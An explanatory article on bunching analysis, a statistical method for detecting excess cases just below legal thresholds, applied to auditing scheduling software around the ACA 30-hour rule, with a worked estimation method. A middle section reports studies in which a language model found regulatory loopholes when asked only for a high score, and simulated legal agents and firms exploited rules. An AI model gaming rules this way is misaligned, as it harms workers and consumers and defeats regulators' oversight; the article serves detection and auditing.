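# Bunching analysis as a way to detect AI systems that game legal thresholds

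## Legal thresholds and what bunching means

Bunching analysis is a statistical method for detecting whether people or firms respond to a numerical threshold in a law. For example, a tax rate may change at a certain income, or a duty may begin once a firm has a certain number of employees. If people or firms adjust their behavior to stay on the side that favors them, more of them than expected end up just on that side of the threshold, and fewer than expected just beyond it. Economists call this excess bunching. They developed the method using tax records, to learn how taxpayers react to tax rates. An auditor might also use it to check whether software steers outcomes to the favorable side of a legal threshold, since software that sets work schedules or prices leaves similar records.

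Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, a large employer in the United States can owe a penalty for a full-time worker to whom it has not offered adequate health coverage. The IRS counts anyone who averages at least 30 hours of service a week as full-time. Suppose a restaurant chain enters wages, expected customers and the penalty into scheduling software, and sets it to find the cheapest roster that covers every shift. The program may keep many workers under 30 hours without being told to, because a roster with many people at 29 hours costs less than one with fewer people at 32. Software that chooses actions to minimize a cost or maximize a score is an optimizer, whether it uses fixed rules, mathematical programming or machine learning. Simpler products already track similar thresholds. *Best Scheduling Software for Predictive Scheduling Laws*, a vendor's guide, lists alerts that flag employees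 who are approaching overtime while the manager is still building the schedule.

The threshold in this case is 30 hours. The running variable, meaning the quantity that the law compares with the threshold, is the worker's average weekly hours of service. These include paid vacation and sick leave, so someone who works 25 hours a week in the kitchen and takes 7 hours of paid leave has 32 hours under the law. The same statute has another threshold at an average of 50 full-time employees. The running variable there is the size of the workforce, which employers compute under IRS instructions from the previous year's monthly counts.

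The safe side is the side that the decision-maker prefers, usually because an obligation does not apply there. It is below the line for the restaurant chain, but above it for some other rules. Salaried workers in the United States are entitled to overtime pay if their salary is under a certain amount, so an employer who wants to avoid paying overtime has a reason to set salaries slightly above that amount. A 2016 federal proposal would have raised it from $455 to $913 a week, and *The Labor Market Effects of Expanding Overtime Coverage* (Quach, 2020) found salaries bunching at $913 in payroll data that covered a sixth of the US workforce. A later version of the paper, which uses changes in state thresholds between 2014 and 2021, also found employers raising salaries above the line to keep workers exempt.

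### Notches and kinks

How strongly a threshold influences decisions depends on how costs change there. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the field, distinguishes notches, where the level of costs jumps, from kinks, where the slope changes.

At a notch, total cost or benefit jumps. Suppose the restaurant pays a worker $20 an hour and offers health insurance that is unaffordable under the statute's test, so the worker buys subsidized coverage on a public exchange. The penalty for such a worker in 2026 is $5,010, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Announces Increases for 2026 ACA Employer Shared Responsibility Penalties*. A year at 29 hours a week costs the restaurant $30,160 in wages. A year at 30 hours costs $31,200 in wages plus the penalty, or $36,210. The 52 extra hours therefore cost $6,050, or about $116 each. Notches also affect taxpayers. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, describes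 a US tax credit for retirement saving under which a married couple with an income of $30,000 could lose as much as $600 by reporting one dollar more.

At a kink, the cost of one more unit changes but total cost does not jump. Under the ordinary overtime rule for hourly workers, for example, an employer might pay $20 for each hour up to 40 and $30 for each hour after that, so a 40-hour week costs $800 and a 41-hour week costs $830. This change is still enough to cause bunching. *Treatment Effects in Bunching Designs* (Goff, 2020) uses a pile-up at 40 hours in weekly paychecks to estimate how the overtime rule affects working time.

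The legal text does not always determine whether a decision-maker responds to a threshold as a kink or a notch. In *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024) studied the income at which South African taxpayers first owe tax. This threshold is legally a kink, but individuals and small firms behaved as if it were a notch. They clustered below it, and their numbers dropped just above it, perhaps because making any payment is a nuisance or because some thought the higher rate applied to their whole income. An optimizer could behave similarly because it uses the costs its operator enters. If the operator entered overtime as a flat charge for crossing 40 hours, the optimizer would treat a legal kink as a notch.

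### The pile-up and the gap

To say that too many workers average 29 hours, analysts have to know how many would do so anyway. The counterfactual distribution is the distribution the running variable would have without the threshold. It can't be observed, so analysts have to estimate it. According to *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, an introductory guide from the World Bank, they usually fit a smooth curve to the cases far from the threshold and extend it across the range near the threshold.

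Suppose that without the 30-hour rule, 100 of the chain's workers would average between 28 and 30 hours, and another 100 between 30 and 32. The actual counts in the records are 160 and 40. The excess mass, the number of cases on the safe side above the counterfactual count, is 60. The missing mass, the shortfall on the other side, is also 60. The two match in this simple example because the schedule moved 60 workers from one side to the other.

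A notch should produce both features because going slightly over the line leaves the employer worse off than staying under it. Suppose each hour of a worker's time brings in $35 and costs $20 in wages, leaving the employer $15. A worker just under 30 hours is then worth about $450 a week. From 30 hours on, the penalty takes away about $96 a week, and the employer needs more than six additional hours to earn it back. Averages between 30 and roughly 36 hours, called the dominated region, are thus worse for the employer than an average just under 30. A 40-hour week lies outside this region, since it yields $504 even after the penalty. An employer who knows these figures and can set hours freely will therefore have some people just under 30 hours, others well above 36, and nobody in between.

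The empty stretch should be even longer for taxpayers. A person who works less to bring their income down to the threshold gains free time as well as a lower tax bill. As Slemrod explains, this means nobody would choose some incomes beyond the dominated region either. Even people who hardly care about tax rates have a reason to move out of the dominated region.

Unlike a notch, a kink does not make any range of hours a plain loss. If an employer must pay $30 instead of $20 for each hour past 40, it drops the extra hours worth less than $30 and keeps those worth more. Some weeks that would have run to 41 or 42 hours end at 40, and longer weeks shrink a little. Kleven and Waseem (2012) point out in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* that a kink creates either a pile-up or a hole, never both. A pile-up with a hole beside it is therefore stronger evidence of a notch than a pile-up alone.

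In real data, the gaps are seldom empty. Kleven and Waseem studied income tax records from Pakistan, where the tax rate on a person's whole income rose at each bracket boundary. They found clear clusters below the boundaries and too few people above them. Yet about 90 percent of the wage earners in the dominated regions had not responded, and neither had 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. Economists attribute this to frictions, meaning anything that stops a decision-maker from reaching the preferred value, such as inattention or the difficulty of changing jobs. Anagol and colleagues model frictions by assuming that people choose among a few available incomes, the nearest of which may lie on the wrong side of the boundary. Shift work is similar. If the restaurant cannot split its eight-hour shifts, it must choose between 24 hours and 32. Software may remove some frictions, especially inattention,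 but it cannot prevent a colleague from calling in sick. Some decision-makers may therefore be responding to the threshold even when the gap is partly filled.

### Why cases gather on the safe side

Bunching can come from real changes in conduct, as when the restaurant schedules people for fewer hours and they work fewer hours. In Pakistan, Kleven and Waseem compared the taxable income that wage earners declared with the wages that third parties reported for them, which are hard to falsify, and concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. A real change can still be contrived. Jerusalem's property tax once charged a higher rate per square meter on apartments of more than 120 square meters, and Slemrod repeats an anecdote that some families bought two adjoining apartments below the limit and knocked down the wall between them. Bunching can also come from changes in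 timing, since a salesperson who has met this year's target can book the next sale in January. Slemrod ranks timing as the easiest response to taxes, accounting as the next easiest, and changes in actual work and saving as the hardest.

The record may also be false. If a worker puts in 33 hours and the timesheet shows 29, a histogram of recorded hours looks the same as if the worker had really stopped at 29. Sometimes the incentives help reveal the falsification. Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, examines a Pakistani rule that taxes companies on turnover once their reported profit rate falls below a certain level. Companies crowded around that level although they had little to gain there from changing their real business, which points to misreported profits. The inference depends on knowing what honest companies would have wanted to do. An auditor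 could rarely argue this way about working hours, because an employer saves as much by actually shortening the week as by falsifying the timesheet.

Habit produces clusters that have nothing to do with law. *Hours Worked and the U.S. Distribution of Real Annual Earnings 1976-2019* (2020) reports a spike at 2,080 hours a year in survey answers, probably because people multiply 40 hours by 52 weeks. Lawmakers also like round numbers, so legal thresholds often sit where habit already produces clusters. Forty hours, for example, is both the start of overtime and the customary working week. Huang (2026) notes in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* that an analyst can measure a spike very precisely and still learn little about the policy if most of the spike would have existed without it. Habit can also hide a response to the law. Five six-hour shifts make exactly 30 hours, which is on the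 costly side of the health insurance threshold, so a custom of working such shifts would partly hide an effort to keep people below it.

Finally, some decision-makers keep a safety margin because they want to comply. A factory with an emissions limit of 100 units cannot control its emissions exactly, so a careful operator aims for 90. Readings therefore cluster around 90 and become less frequent toward 100. Regulators sometimes ask for software that helps people comply. In September 2025, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Recommended Software Specifications to Support Fast Food Employers' Compliance* listed features that scheduling programs should have to help restaurants follow the city's rules on predictable schedules. A program with those features would steer schedules to the permitted side of a legal threshold at the regulator's request.

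These causes differ in legal standing. Lawful avoidance means changing what one actually does so that an obligation never arises, as when the restaurant really does keep a worker at 29 hours (though another rule may still forbid this in a given case). Evasion means hiding the fact that an obligation has arisen, as with the false timesheet. Compliance means moving cases to the side of the line that the law is meant to encourage. The boundary between avoidance and compliance depends on the law's purpose. The US Gas Guzzler Tax on new cars falls in steps as fuel economy improves, so a manufacturer that adjusts a model just enough to reach the next step saves tax and also does a little of what the tax is meant to encourage. A 29-hour schedule obeys the text of the health insurance rule but leaves the worker without the coverage that the rule was written to promote. All of these can look alike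 on a chart of the running variable, so bunching alone does not prove wrongdoing.

### What an audit must establish

An auditor who suspects that a scheduling program is gaming the 30-hour threshold has to determine first whether there is an excess of schedules just below 30 hours, then whether the threshold caused it, and finally whether an automated system produced it.

Analysts test for an excess by comparing the records with a counterfactual distribution. Finding no excess does not rule out gaming, because a program that spread workers evenly between 20 and 29 hours would keep all of them under the threshold without creating a spike just below it.

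It is harder to show that the threshold caused the excess. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, calls bunching compelling evidence of some response to incentives if the distribution would have been smooth without them. That condition fails when many people choose the same value out of habit. The most persuasive evidence comes from thresholds that appear, move or vanish. When Pakistan let wage earners choose a tax schedule without the notches in 2008, the clusters and gaps at the old boundaries disappeared. Habit is an unlikely explanation for the bunching at $913 a week, since hardly anyone would choose that salary by custom. The proposal to set the threshold there was blocked a week before it was due to take effect, so employers had bunched pay at a threshold that never became binding. Auditors should therefore look at the thresholds that decision-makers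 expected as well as those in force.

Even clear evidence of steering doesn't show who or what did it. Taxpayers and employers produced the clusters in these studies, and a restaurant manager with a spreadsheet can keep every employee at 29 hours. If a program built the schedule, payroll records would look the same whether it arrived at 29 hours by minimizing cost or a manager set a cap of 29 and left the program to fill in the shifts.

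## Evidence that automated systems steer towards legal thresholds

Vendors sell software that helps employers keep workers to 29 hours. WorkforceHub's *Five Things You Can do to Avoid ACA Penalties* describes TimeSimplicity, a scheduling product that lets the employer set an hour limit for each worker. If a manager tries to add a shift for someone who is already at 29 hours, the program displays a warning. A companion timekeeping product alerts managers to employees who are approaching 30. In a press release, HotSchedules (2015) announced ACAdvisor, a similar module for restaurants. It shows each worker's full-time or part-time status and the relevant hour thresholds while managers plan shifts or approve trades, and it can generate schedules that fit both that status and the company's "labor strategy".

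Vendors' descriptions are good evidence that software on the market takes account of the 30-hour threshold, but not that it changes anyone's hours. Neither company describes a program that refuses to book the shift, so managers can presumably dismiss the warning, and neither company gives figures on how often they do. The warning is also useful to employers who mean to offer health coverage, because they need to know which workers are about to qualify for it.

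The two designs would produce different patterns in the records. The legal threshold applies to a worker's average hours, but a warning at 29 hours applies to each week's schedule. If managers obey the warning, weekly hours will bunch at or below 29. ACAdvisor tracks hours over a look-back period, the months over which the employer averages them. A manager using it could give someone 38 hours in a busy week and 20 in a quiet one, and only the average would fall just under 30. An auditor who examined only weekly hours would miss the second pattern.

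How much any such feature matters depends on how people apply the law when they make schedules. In *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, Lynn and colleagues (2025) conducted 38 interviews and examined 38 product websites to learn how developers code scheduling rules, how managers override them and how agencies enforce them. The study covers Fair Workweek laws, which require employers in some cities to announce schedules in advance and pay extra for late changes, but not the 30-hour rule. One manager's software only flagged violations, and she wished it would block them, so a hard limit can also help employers comply with the law.

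### Language models in simulated rule systems

In the scheduling products, a person decides where the limit goes. An optimizer might also find a profitable limit on its own, by reading the rules and trying to score well under them. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether language models find loopholes this way. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before lawmakers or courts closed known loopholes. Another 20 are synthetic systems with planted loopholes, drafted by a language model and checked by people. The last 20 move the synthetic systems to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that a model cannot rely on its knowledge of real institutions.

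The model in training was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. Its prompt contained the rules, the scoring criteria and a list of patches, which are rules added to close particular loopholes. The prompt also included an instruction to get a high score, but no mention of loopholes. In each round the model wrote six plans in ordinary prose. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, acted as the simulator. It translated each plan into actions from a fixed list that Qwen could not see, worked out their consequences from a written description of how the system behaves, and counted the points.

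Whenever a plan successfully exploited a loophole, Gemini wrote a patch against it and added the patch to the next prompt, so the model had to find another loophole or a way around the patch. A plan that broke a patch, or that the simulator could not use, earned no reward. Any other plan earned a base reward of 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the round. Training then made plans with above-average rewards more likely. Ten rounds produced 60 plans for each rule system.

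For the real regulations, Liu and colleagues compared these plans with the amendments that had actually closed the loopholes. The model found the matching loophole for 61.25 percent of the amendments (recall), and 90.85 percent of its strategies matched some amendment (precision). Three other methods had the same budget of 60 plans but did not train the model. Best-of-N drew all 60 at once, iterative prompting added patches along the way, and evolutionary search combined and altered the best plans.

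| Method | Recall, real regulations | Precision, real regulations | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Training helped with the real regulations, but the untrained model already found more than half of the loopholes. In the fictional worlds, sampling 60 plans worked better than training. The results are therefore stronger evidence that language models can find loopholes when asked for a high score than that reinforcement learning makes them do so. The distinction matters little to an auditor, because an employer could use either a trained or an untrained model. Memory may explain part of the recall on real regulations, since news reports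 and policy documents had described those loopholes, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because every method also did well in the fictional worlds.

The wording of the request also mattered. Qwen often refused when the prompt told it outright to hack the system, but it almost never refused when the prompt asked for a high score, even though its plans still exploited loopholes. A request for the cheapest roster would sound just as harmless. Heavier penalties did not help much. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring criteria by up to 20, which delayed the first loophole but left overall recall nearly unchanged.

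Most of these loopholes have little to do with numerical thresholds. The real regulations cover drug patents, bankruptcy and airline tickets, among other subjects. For airline tickets, the model proposed "hidden city" trips, in which the traveler books a cheap connecting flight and gets off at the layover. Only one of the ten loophole types that guided the synthetic systems involves staying on the right side of a number. A few cases involve thresholds more clearly. In one, the model planned a regional airline made up entirely of 19-seat aircraft, under rules that were less strict for planes with fewer than 30 seats. The NBA salary cap, a numerical limit, was one of five systems on which Liu and colleagues ran training for 100 rounds. The model recovered 30 percent of the historical amendments for the salary cap and 70 to 80 percent for the other four systems. One system is too few to show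 that models are worse at numerical rules, but this result gives no reason to assume that the overall recall figure applies to them.

SocioHack also produces the wrong kind of data for a bunching test. The test needs many separate numerical choices, such as the seat counts of hundreds of airlines or the hours of hundreds of workers, but a plan to fly 19-seat aircraft is a single strategy described in prose.

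Another weakness is that Gemini simulated the institutions, scored the plans, wrote the patches and judged which plans matched which amendments. Liu and colleagues checked parts of this against human judgment. In a sample of 100 pairs of plans and amendments, Gemini's verdict matched the human one in 93. One of the exceptions was the 19-seat fleet, which people counted as a match and Gemini did not. Human reviewers also accepted about 90 percent of Gemini's translations of plans into actions. A concern that is harder to rule out is that training may have taught the model to write plans that Gemini scores highly rather than plans that exploit the rules. To test this, Liu and colleagues showed the model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. This is some evidence against the concern, but training can push a model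 toward plans that score well even if the model can't identify them when asked.

An earlier simulation suggests that exploitation may not require learning. In *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025), software agents played plaintiff and defendant under coded rules of court procedure. They exploited the rules through tactics such as repeated requests for documents, which raised the other side's costs without drawing sanctions. None of these exploits involved numerical thresholds. An agent trained by reinforcement learning won most often. The agent that followed a few hand-written rules won least often but had by far the highest exploit scores, averaging more than 20, compared with about 1 for the trained agent. Badhe devised the score, which combines measures such as cost and delay, and nobody has compared the results with real litigation. Still, an auditor should not clear a scheduling program merely because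 it contains no machine learning.

### Simulated firms near a threshold

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates how a population of decision-makers behaves near a legal line, which neither SocioHack nor *LegalSim* shows. Each run has 80 firms and a legal limit on how risky their conduct may be. The limit starts at 0.58 on an abstract scale. In each of 240 periods, every firm picks one of seven strategies, ranging from generous overcompliance to open violation. The firms learn by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each firm keeps a table of how well each strategy has worked in each situation and comes to favor the better ones. They also copy profitable competitors.

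The simulation keeps a firm's conduct apart from the recorded value that the regulator sees, and measures clustering in each. Clustering in conduct is the share of firms whose true risk r lies in a narrow band just inside the limit θ:

0 ≤ θ − r ≤ 0.045

With the limit at 0.58, the band runs from 0.535 to 0.58. Clustering in the recorded signal is the share of firms whose recorded risk falls in that band. Both measures are shares that are not compared with a counterfactual distribution, so only the differences between sets of rules are informative.

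The main comparison is between vague rules, which leave firms unsure where the limit lies, and machine-readable rules, which a computer can apply directly. The results below are averages over the last 30 percent of each run. Consumer harm is an index used in the model.

| Rules | Runs | Clustering in conduct | Clustering in the recorded signal | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 30 | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 |
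| Machine-readable | 30 | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 |
| Vague, but with a more precise signal | 12 | 0.376 | 0.370 | 0.179 |
| Machine-readable, with regular updates | 30 | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable, with randomized audits and outcome checks | 30 | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 |

Machine-readable rules raised clustering in conduct from 0.367 to 0.411 and clustering in the recorded signal from 0.281 to 0.403. Most of the larger increase in the recorded signal came from better measurement. In a run that improved the regulator's measurements but left out the other effects of machine-readable rules, recorded clustering rose to 0.370, while clustering in conduct barely changed.

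The same thing could happen with real records. Suppose 100 factories each emit 97 units under a limit of 100. A crude meter that can be off by 10 units scatters their readings between 87 and 107. If the regulator installs accurate meters, all the readings will be 97, and a chart will show a new cluster just below the limit even though no factory has changed anything. An employer that replaces paper timesheets with scheduling software may create the same illusion, because the software often comes with more accurate timekeeping. The opposite error is also possible, as in He's model, where the signal understated how many firms were near the limit when the rules were vague.

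The pattern also differs from the pile-up and gap that a notch should produce. Machine-readable rules increased the share of firms just inside the limit, but they also increased the share in violation, from about 22 to 27 percent. An auditor who required missing mass beyond the limit as evidence would have overlooked these firms.

The simulation's parameters, including costs, profits and penalties, are invented, and the result depends heavily on the choice of strategies. Three of the seven strategies aim for a point inside the band and cost the firm less than half as much as ordinary compliance, so firms seeking profit often end up there. Under these assumptions, clearer rules can draw even more firms into the band, but the effect depends on the band's width. The gap in conduct between vague and machine-readable rules is 0.045 for the standard band but 0.012 for one nearly twice as wide.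 The comparison also applies only partly to a rule like the 30-hour threshold, which was already a plain number before software was used to read it. For such a rule, software would have to affect conduct through other channels in the model, such as faster adjustment and easier copying.

The simulation also included possible remedies. Updating the limit and the audit rate in response to harm or clustering reduced consumer harm slightly and had no reliable effect on clustering in conduct. Another design combined randomized audits with outcome checks, which trigger a review when there are signs of harm, even if the firm is on the permitted side of the limit. This design lowered clustering in conduct from 0.411 to 0.380 and consumer harm from 0.202 to 0.177 without raising the expected number of audits. About 80 percent of firms still used strategies that exploit the edge of the rules, down from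 87 percent.

A smaller set of 12 runs removed one component at a time and showed that the outcome checks accounted for most of the reduction in harm. Consumer harm rose from 0.177 back to 0.197 without them, but only to 0.179 without the random element in the audits. Auditing a third more often, with neither component, left harm at 0.196. If real firms behaved like those in the model, a regulator would gain more by looking at what happens to workers or consumers than by adding inspections at the threshold. But the outcome checks work in the model because the regulator can see at least part of the harm. A worker who goes without health coverage because a schedule stopped at 29 hours may be harder to identify.

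### The missing field study

No published field study appears to link the adoption of AI or other software to bunching at a legal threshold. *When Less Is More* (2026), the closest work, examines an employer that required its staff to use AI and set a target of 200 queries, which it later cut to 100. Monthly figures for the company's branches bunched around both targets. Because the employees were adjusting their own use of AI to meet a management target, the study doesn't show whether software adjusts employees' hours to stay under a legal threshold, which is what an auditor would want to know.

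He suggests testing next whether real firms cluster near thresholds after rules go digital. For the 30-hour rule, comparing hours before and after the software arrived would not be enough. HotSchedules launched its module in January 2015, when employers were preparing for the new penalties, so the comparison could not separate the software's effect from that of the penalties. A study would need employers that faced the same penalties but adopted the software at different times, and timekeeping records whose accuracy did not change with adoption.

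## Measuring the excess: data, method and a worked example

Most of the work in a bunching analysis is estimating the counterfactual distribution. The usual procedure comes from three papers. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010), Emmanuel Saez showed how to infer the size of people's responses from the number who bunch at a kink. His basic model implies a sharp spike, but real bunching usually spreads over a range of incomes. In *Adjustment Costs and Labor Supply Elasticities* (2011), Chetty and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve to the counts of Danish wage earners on either side of the bunching and measured the excess above that curve. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), Kleven and Waseem extended the procedure to notches and used the gap beyond the threshold to estimate how many people had failed to respond.

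### Preparing the data

The running variable must match the legal definition exactly, including any exemptions and averaging period. A payroll file that omits paid leave, for example, would place some full-time workers below the 30-hour threshold. Enough such errors flatten the pile-up or shift it away from the threshold. In a 1999 version of his paper, Saez used tax returns because the common household surveys did not record income and deductions precisely enough to place a family on the tax schedule. He suspected that this imprecision was partly why economists had studied bunching so little.

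Analysts can check the running variable by recomputing the legal outcome from it. Chetty and colleagues wrote a program that calculated each person's tax from the data, and for 95 percent of the population the result was within 5 kroner (less than a dollar) of the actual bill. An auditor could likewise work out which employees count as full-time and compare the list with the employer's own filings. If the two often disagree, the running variable is probably wrong. When the threshold changes from year to year, as the Danish one did, analysts subtract that year's threshold from each observation so that the threshold is always at zero.

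The next step is to sort the cases into bins of equal width and count them. At a notch, the edge of a bin should fall exactly on the threshold so that no bin mixes cases from both sides. The threshold value itself belongs in the bin for the side where the law places it. A Pakistani taxpayer whose income was exactly at a bracket boundary still paid the lower rate, so that value goes in the bin below, but a worker who averages exactly 30 hours counts as full-time, so 30 goes in the bin above. At a kink, people who aim for the threshold may miss it in either direction, so analysts often center a bin on it. Chetty and colleagues used bins of 1,000 kroner (about $170), with the middle one extending 500 kroner on either side of the cutoff.

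Narrow bins show sharp spikes best, but they are noisier because each holds fewer cases. Saez drew narrow-binned histograms to see whether any sizable group of American taxpayers hit the kinks exactly. He saw no spikes, so he switched to smoothed density estimates, which show broad humps better. For working hours, the bin width should also be a multiple of the unit in which the employer records time. If time clocks round to the quarter-hour, bins 0.4 hours wide will contain two possible values in some places and one in others, giving the histogram a sawtooth pattern unrelated to behavior. If halving the bin width changes the estimate a lot, the original width was probably a poor choice.

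### Fitting the curve

The analyst now marks a window around the threshold, wide enough to include all the bins whose counts the threshold may have changed, and fits a polynomial to the bins outside it. In practice a single regression does both jobs:

cⱼ = β₀ + β₁zⱼ + β₂zⱼ² + … + βₚzⱼᵖ + γⱼ + errorⱼ

Here cⱼ is the number of cases in bin j, zⱼ is the value of the running variable in that bin, and p is the degree of the polynomial. The term γⱼ is a separate adjustment for each bin inside the window, and is zero outside it. These adjustments fit the counts inside the window exactly, so only the bins outside it determine the shape of the curve. The counterfactual count, ĉⱼ, is the fitted value without γⱼ.

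Early studies chose the window by eye. Chetty and colleagues excluded 7,500 kroner on each side of the cutoff. If the window is too narrow, some of the bunched cases fall outside it and pull the curve up, which makes the excess look smaller than it is. Anagol and colleagues simulated taxpayers who could choose only among scattered income opportunities, and found that the conventional method underestimated their responsiveness by as much as 50 percent in some specifications. In more than 90 percent of the simulations, the 95 percent confidence interval missed the true value. Their alternative uses no window and estimates the typical distance between opportunities from the spread of the pile-up. When they applied it to small businesses in South Africa, the conventional estimates were about half as large as theirs.

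If the excess keeps growing as the analyst widens the window, the original window was too narrow. A very wide window also has a drawback, because the curve then has to cross a long stretch without data. The window can be asymmetric. Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, found that people subject to the US Social Security earnings test, which reduces the benefits of those who earn above a limit, bunched disproportionately below the kink.

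The degree of the polynomial also affects the estimate. A low degree can miss a real bend in the distribution and count it as excess, while a high one can fit random bumps. Kleven and Waseem used a fifth-degree polynomial, and Chetty and colleagues a seventh-degree one. At Denmark's top income cutoff, where the tax rate rose sharply, the estimated excess barely changed with the degree. At the middle cutoff, where the increase was smaller, the estimate was already tiny and shrank to zero as the degree rose. An auditor should give little weight to an excess that disappears this way.

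Round numbers need separate treatment. Almost 60 percent of self-employed Pakistanis reported incomes in whole thousands of rupees, and the bracket boundaries were also round numbers, so comparing the data with a smooth curve would have meant mistaking ordinary rounding for a response to the tax. Kleven and Waseem separately analyzed the people who did not round, although this can understate the response, since anyone who moves exactly to the boundary becomes a rounder. They also added terms to the regression that measure how many extra people report each kind of round number elsewhere in the distribution. These terms cover monthly as well as yearly figures, because an income of 240,000 rupees, for example, is also a round 20,000 a month and attracts more people than 230,000. For working hours, the equivalent would be terms for whole numbers of common shifts.

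Even a curve that passes these checks may be wrong inside the window, where there is nothing to test it against.

### Counting and balancing

With the curve in place, the excess mass B is the sum of the differences between observed and counterfactual counts on the safe side of the window. The missing mass M is the corresponding shortfall on the other side:

B = Σ(cⱼ − ĉⱼ), over the bins on the safe side

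M = Σ(ĉⱼ − cⱼ), over the bins on the costly side

At a kink, where people may land slightly on either side, B covers the whole window instead.

A raw count depends on the size of the dataset, so economists often divide B by the average counterfactual count per bin near the threshold. Chetty and colleagues call this ratio b. At the top Danish cutoff it was 0.81, meaning the excess was 81 percent of the number of people who would normally be in one 1,000-kroner bin. The ratio varied widely between groups. It was 1.79 for married women, 0.25 for single men and 3.54 for schoolteachers, while military personnel showed no detectable excess. An auditor who pools all workers could similarly miss strong bunching in one job category.

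People who moved to the threshold came from elsewhere in the distribution, so the total under the curve should equal the total number of people. Chetty and colleagues build this requirement into the fit. Their first estimate overstates the excess because it ignores that the extra people at the kink came from higher incomes. They raise the curve at incomes above the kink, recalculate the excess, and repeat until the totals agree.

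At a notch, the same requirement means that the excess mass B should equal the missing mass M. Kleven and Waseem use this to decide where the window ends. The near end is easy to see because the pile-up is sharp, but the far end is harder to see because the gap fades out gradually. A chapter of *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* explains that they first place the far end just above the threshold, which makes the missing mass much smaller than the excess. They then move it outward in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until the two are equal.

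An analyst who chooses the window so that the excess below the threshold equals the missing mass above it cannot cite that balance as evidence, because the procedure guarantees it. The analyst still has to check whether the far end of the window is plausible and stays in place when the degree of the polynomial changes. At the four upper notches that Kleven and Waseem studied among the self-employed, the far end lay 35,000 to 40,000 rupees above the threshold, well short of the next notch. They left the lower notches out of the estimates because they could not rule out that people had come from the entire bracket above or beyond.

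If the analyst has fixed the window in some other way, a missing mass much larger than the excess suggests that some cases moved out of the window or left the data, perhaps because the employer cut people to 20 hours or eliminated their jobs. An excess much larger than the missing mass instead suggests that the window ends too soon or that part of the pile-up comes from habit.

### Uncertainty and placebo thresholds

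Analysts usually estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap. They reassign the residuals (the differences between the actual counts and the fitted values) to bins at random, drawing with replacement, and repeat the whole calculation on the resulting artificial counts. After many repetitions, the standard deviation of the results is the standard error. The Danish estimate of 0.81 had a standard error of 0.05.

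Chetty and colleagues had records for nearly the whole population, so they interpret this figure as error from the choice of polynomial rather than from sampling. It captures only part of that error, because a curve can fit the outside bins closely and still be wrong in the middle. Econometricians are working on intervals that allow for this bias, and Huang describes one such method by Song (2025). Resampling residuals also does not account for the possibility that a single program may have set the hours of thousands of workers. An auditor with data from many employers should resample whole employers instead.

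A more direct check is to repeat the analysis at placebo thresholds, values with no legal meaning. If the method finds a large excess at many of them, an excess at the real threshold is weak evidence. Suppose an auditor tries 19 placebo values and the real threshold has a larger excess than any of them. If the threshold had no effect and the 20 values were otherwise alike, this would happen about one time in 20. The placebo values therefore need to resemble the real one. Thirty hours is a round number and equals five six-hour shifts, so 20 and 35 are fairer comparisons than 27.3. The placebo windows should not overlap the real one, or the gap and pile-up there will distort the placebo results.

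Former thresholds make especially good placebos because they were once as attractive as the current ones. Lu, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching*, studied a Chinese health insurance program that stopped reimbursing outpatient care once a patient's eligible spending for the year reached a cap. The cap rose from 600 yuan in 2011 to 800 yuan in 2012. They estimate that the patients who cut back the most to stay at the 800-yuan cap gave up 174 yuan of care, or about 18 percent of their spending. When they applied the same procedure to the old 600-yuan cap in 2012, the estimate was 1 yuan.

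Pakistan's turnover tax allows a similar check. Among firms facing the higher profit tax rate, the excess of companies near the profit rate at which the turnover tax took effect was 4.44 times the height of the counterfactual in years when the tax applied, and 0.02 times in 2008, when the government had suspended it. The tax returned in 2009, and its rate doubled in 2010. The doubling moved the kink from a profit rate of 1.43 percent to 2.86 percent, and the companies then bunched around the new value.

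A group that the threshold does not affect can serve the same purpose. Members of China's insurance program for urban employees had far higher caps, and the distribution of their spending was smooth through both 600 and 800 yuan. Lu and colleagues also use this group in place of a polynomial. They adjust the level and slope of its distribution to match the main group's below the cap, then use the adjusted distribution as the counterfactual above it. This works only if the threshold does not indirectly affect the comparison group. In Chetty and colleagues' model, employers design jobs around the tax cutoff that most of their workers face, so even workers with no reason to stop at the cutoff end up there. Similarly, workers' hours at small employers exempt from the health insurance penalty could pile up at 29 if those employers copied the schedules of larger ones.

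### From the count to the response distance

The excess mass shows how many cases moved, but not how far. The response distance, Δz, is how far above the threshold a case could have been and still have moved to it. At a kink, everyone who would otherwise have been within that distance joins the pile-up. Their number is roughly the area of a rectangle whose height is the counterfactual density at the threshold, h₀, and whose width is the response distance:

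B ≈ h₀ × Δz

The density is the number of cases per unit of the running variable. If it slopes noticeably, the average of its values at the two ends of the interval is more accurate than its value at the threshold. In Denmark, an excess of 0.81 bins implies a response distance of about 810 kroner, or $135. The cutoff in 2000 was 267,600 kroner, so this is an income change of only about 0.3 percent, but the pile-up is still easy to see on a chart.

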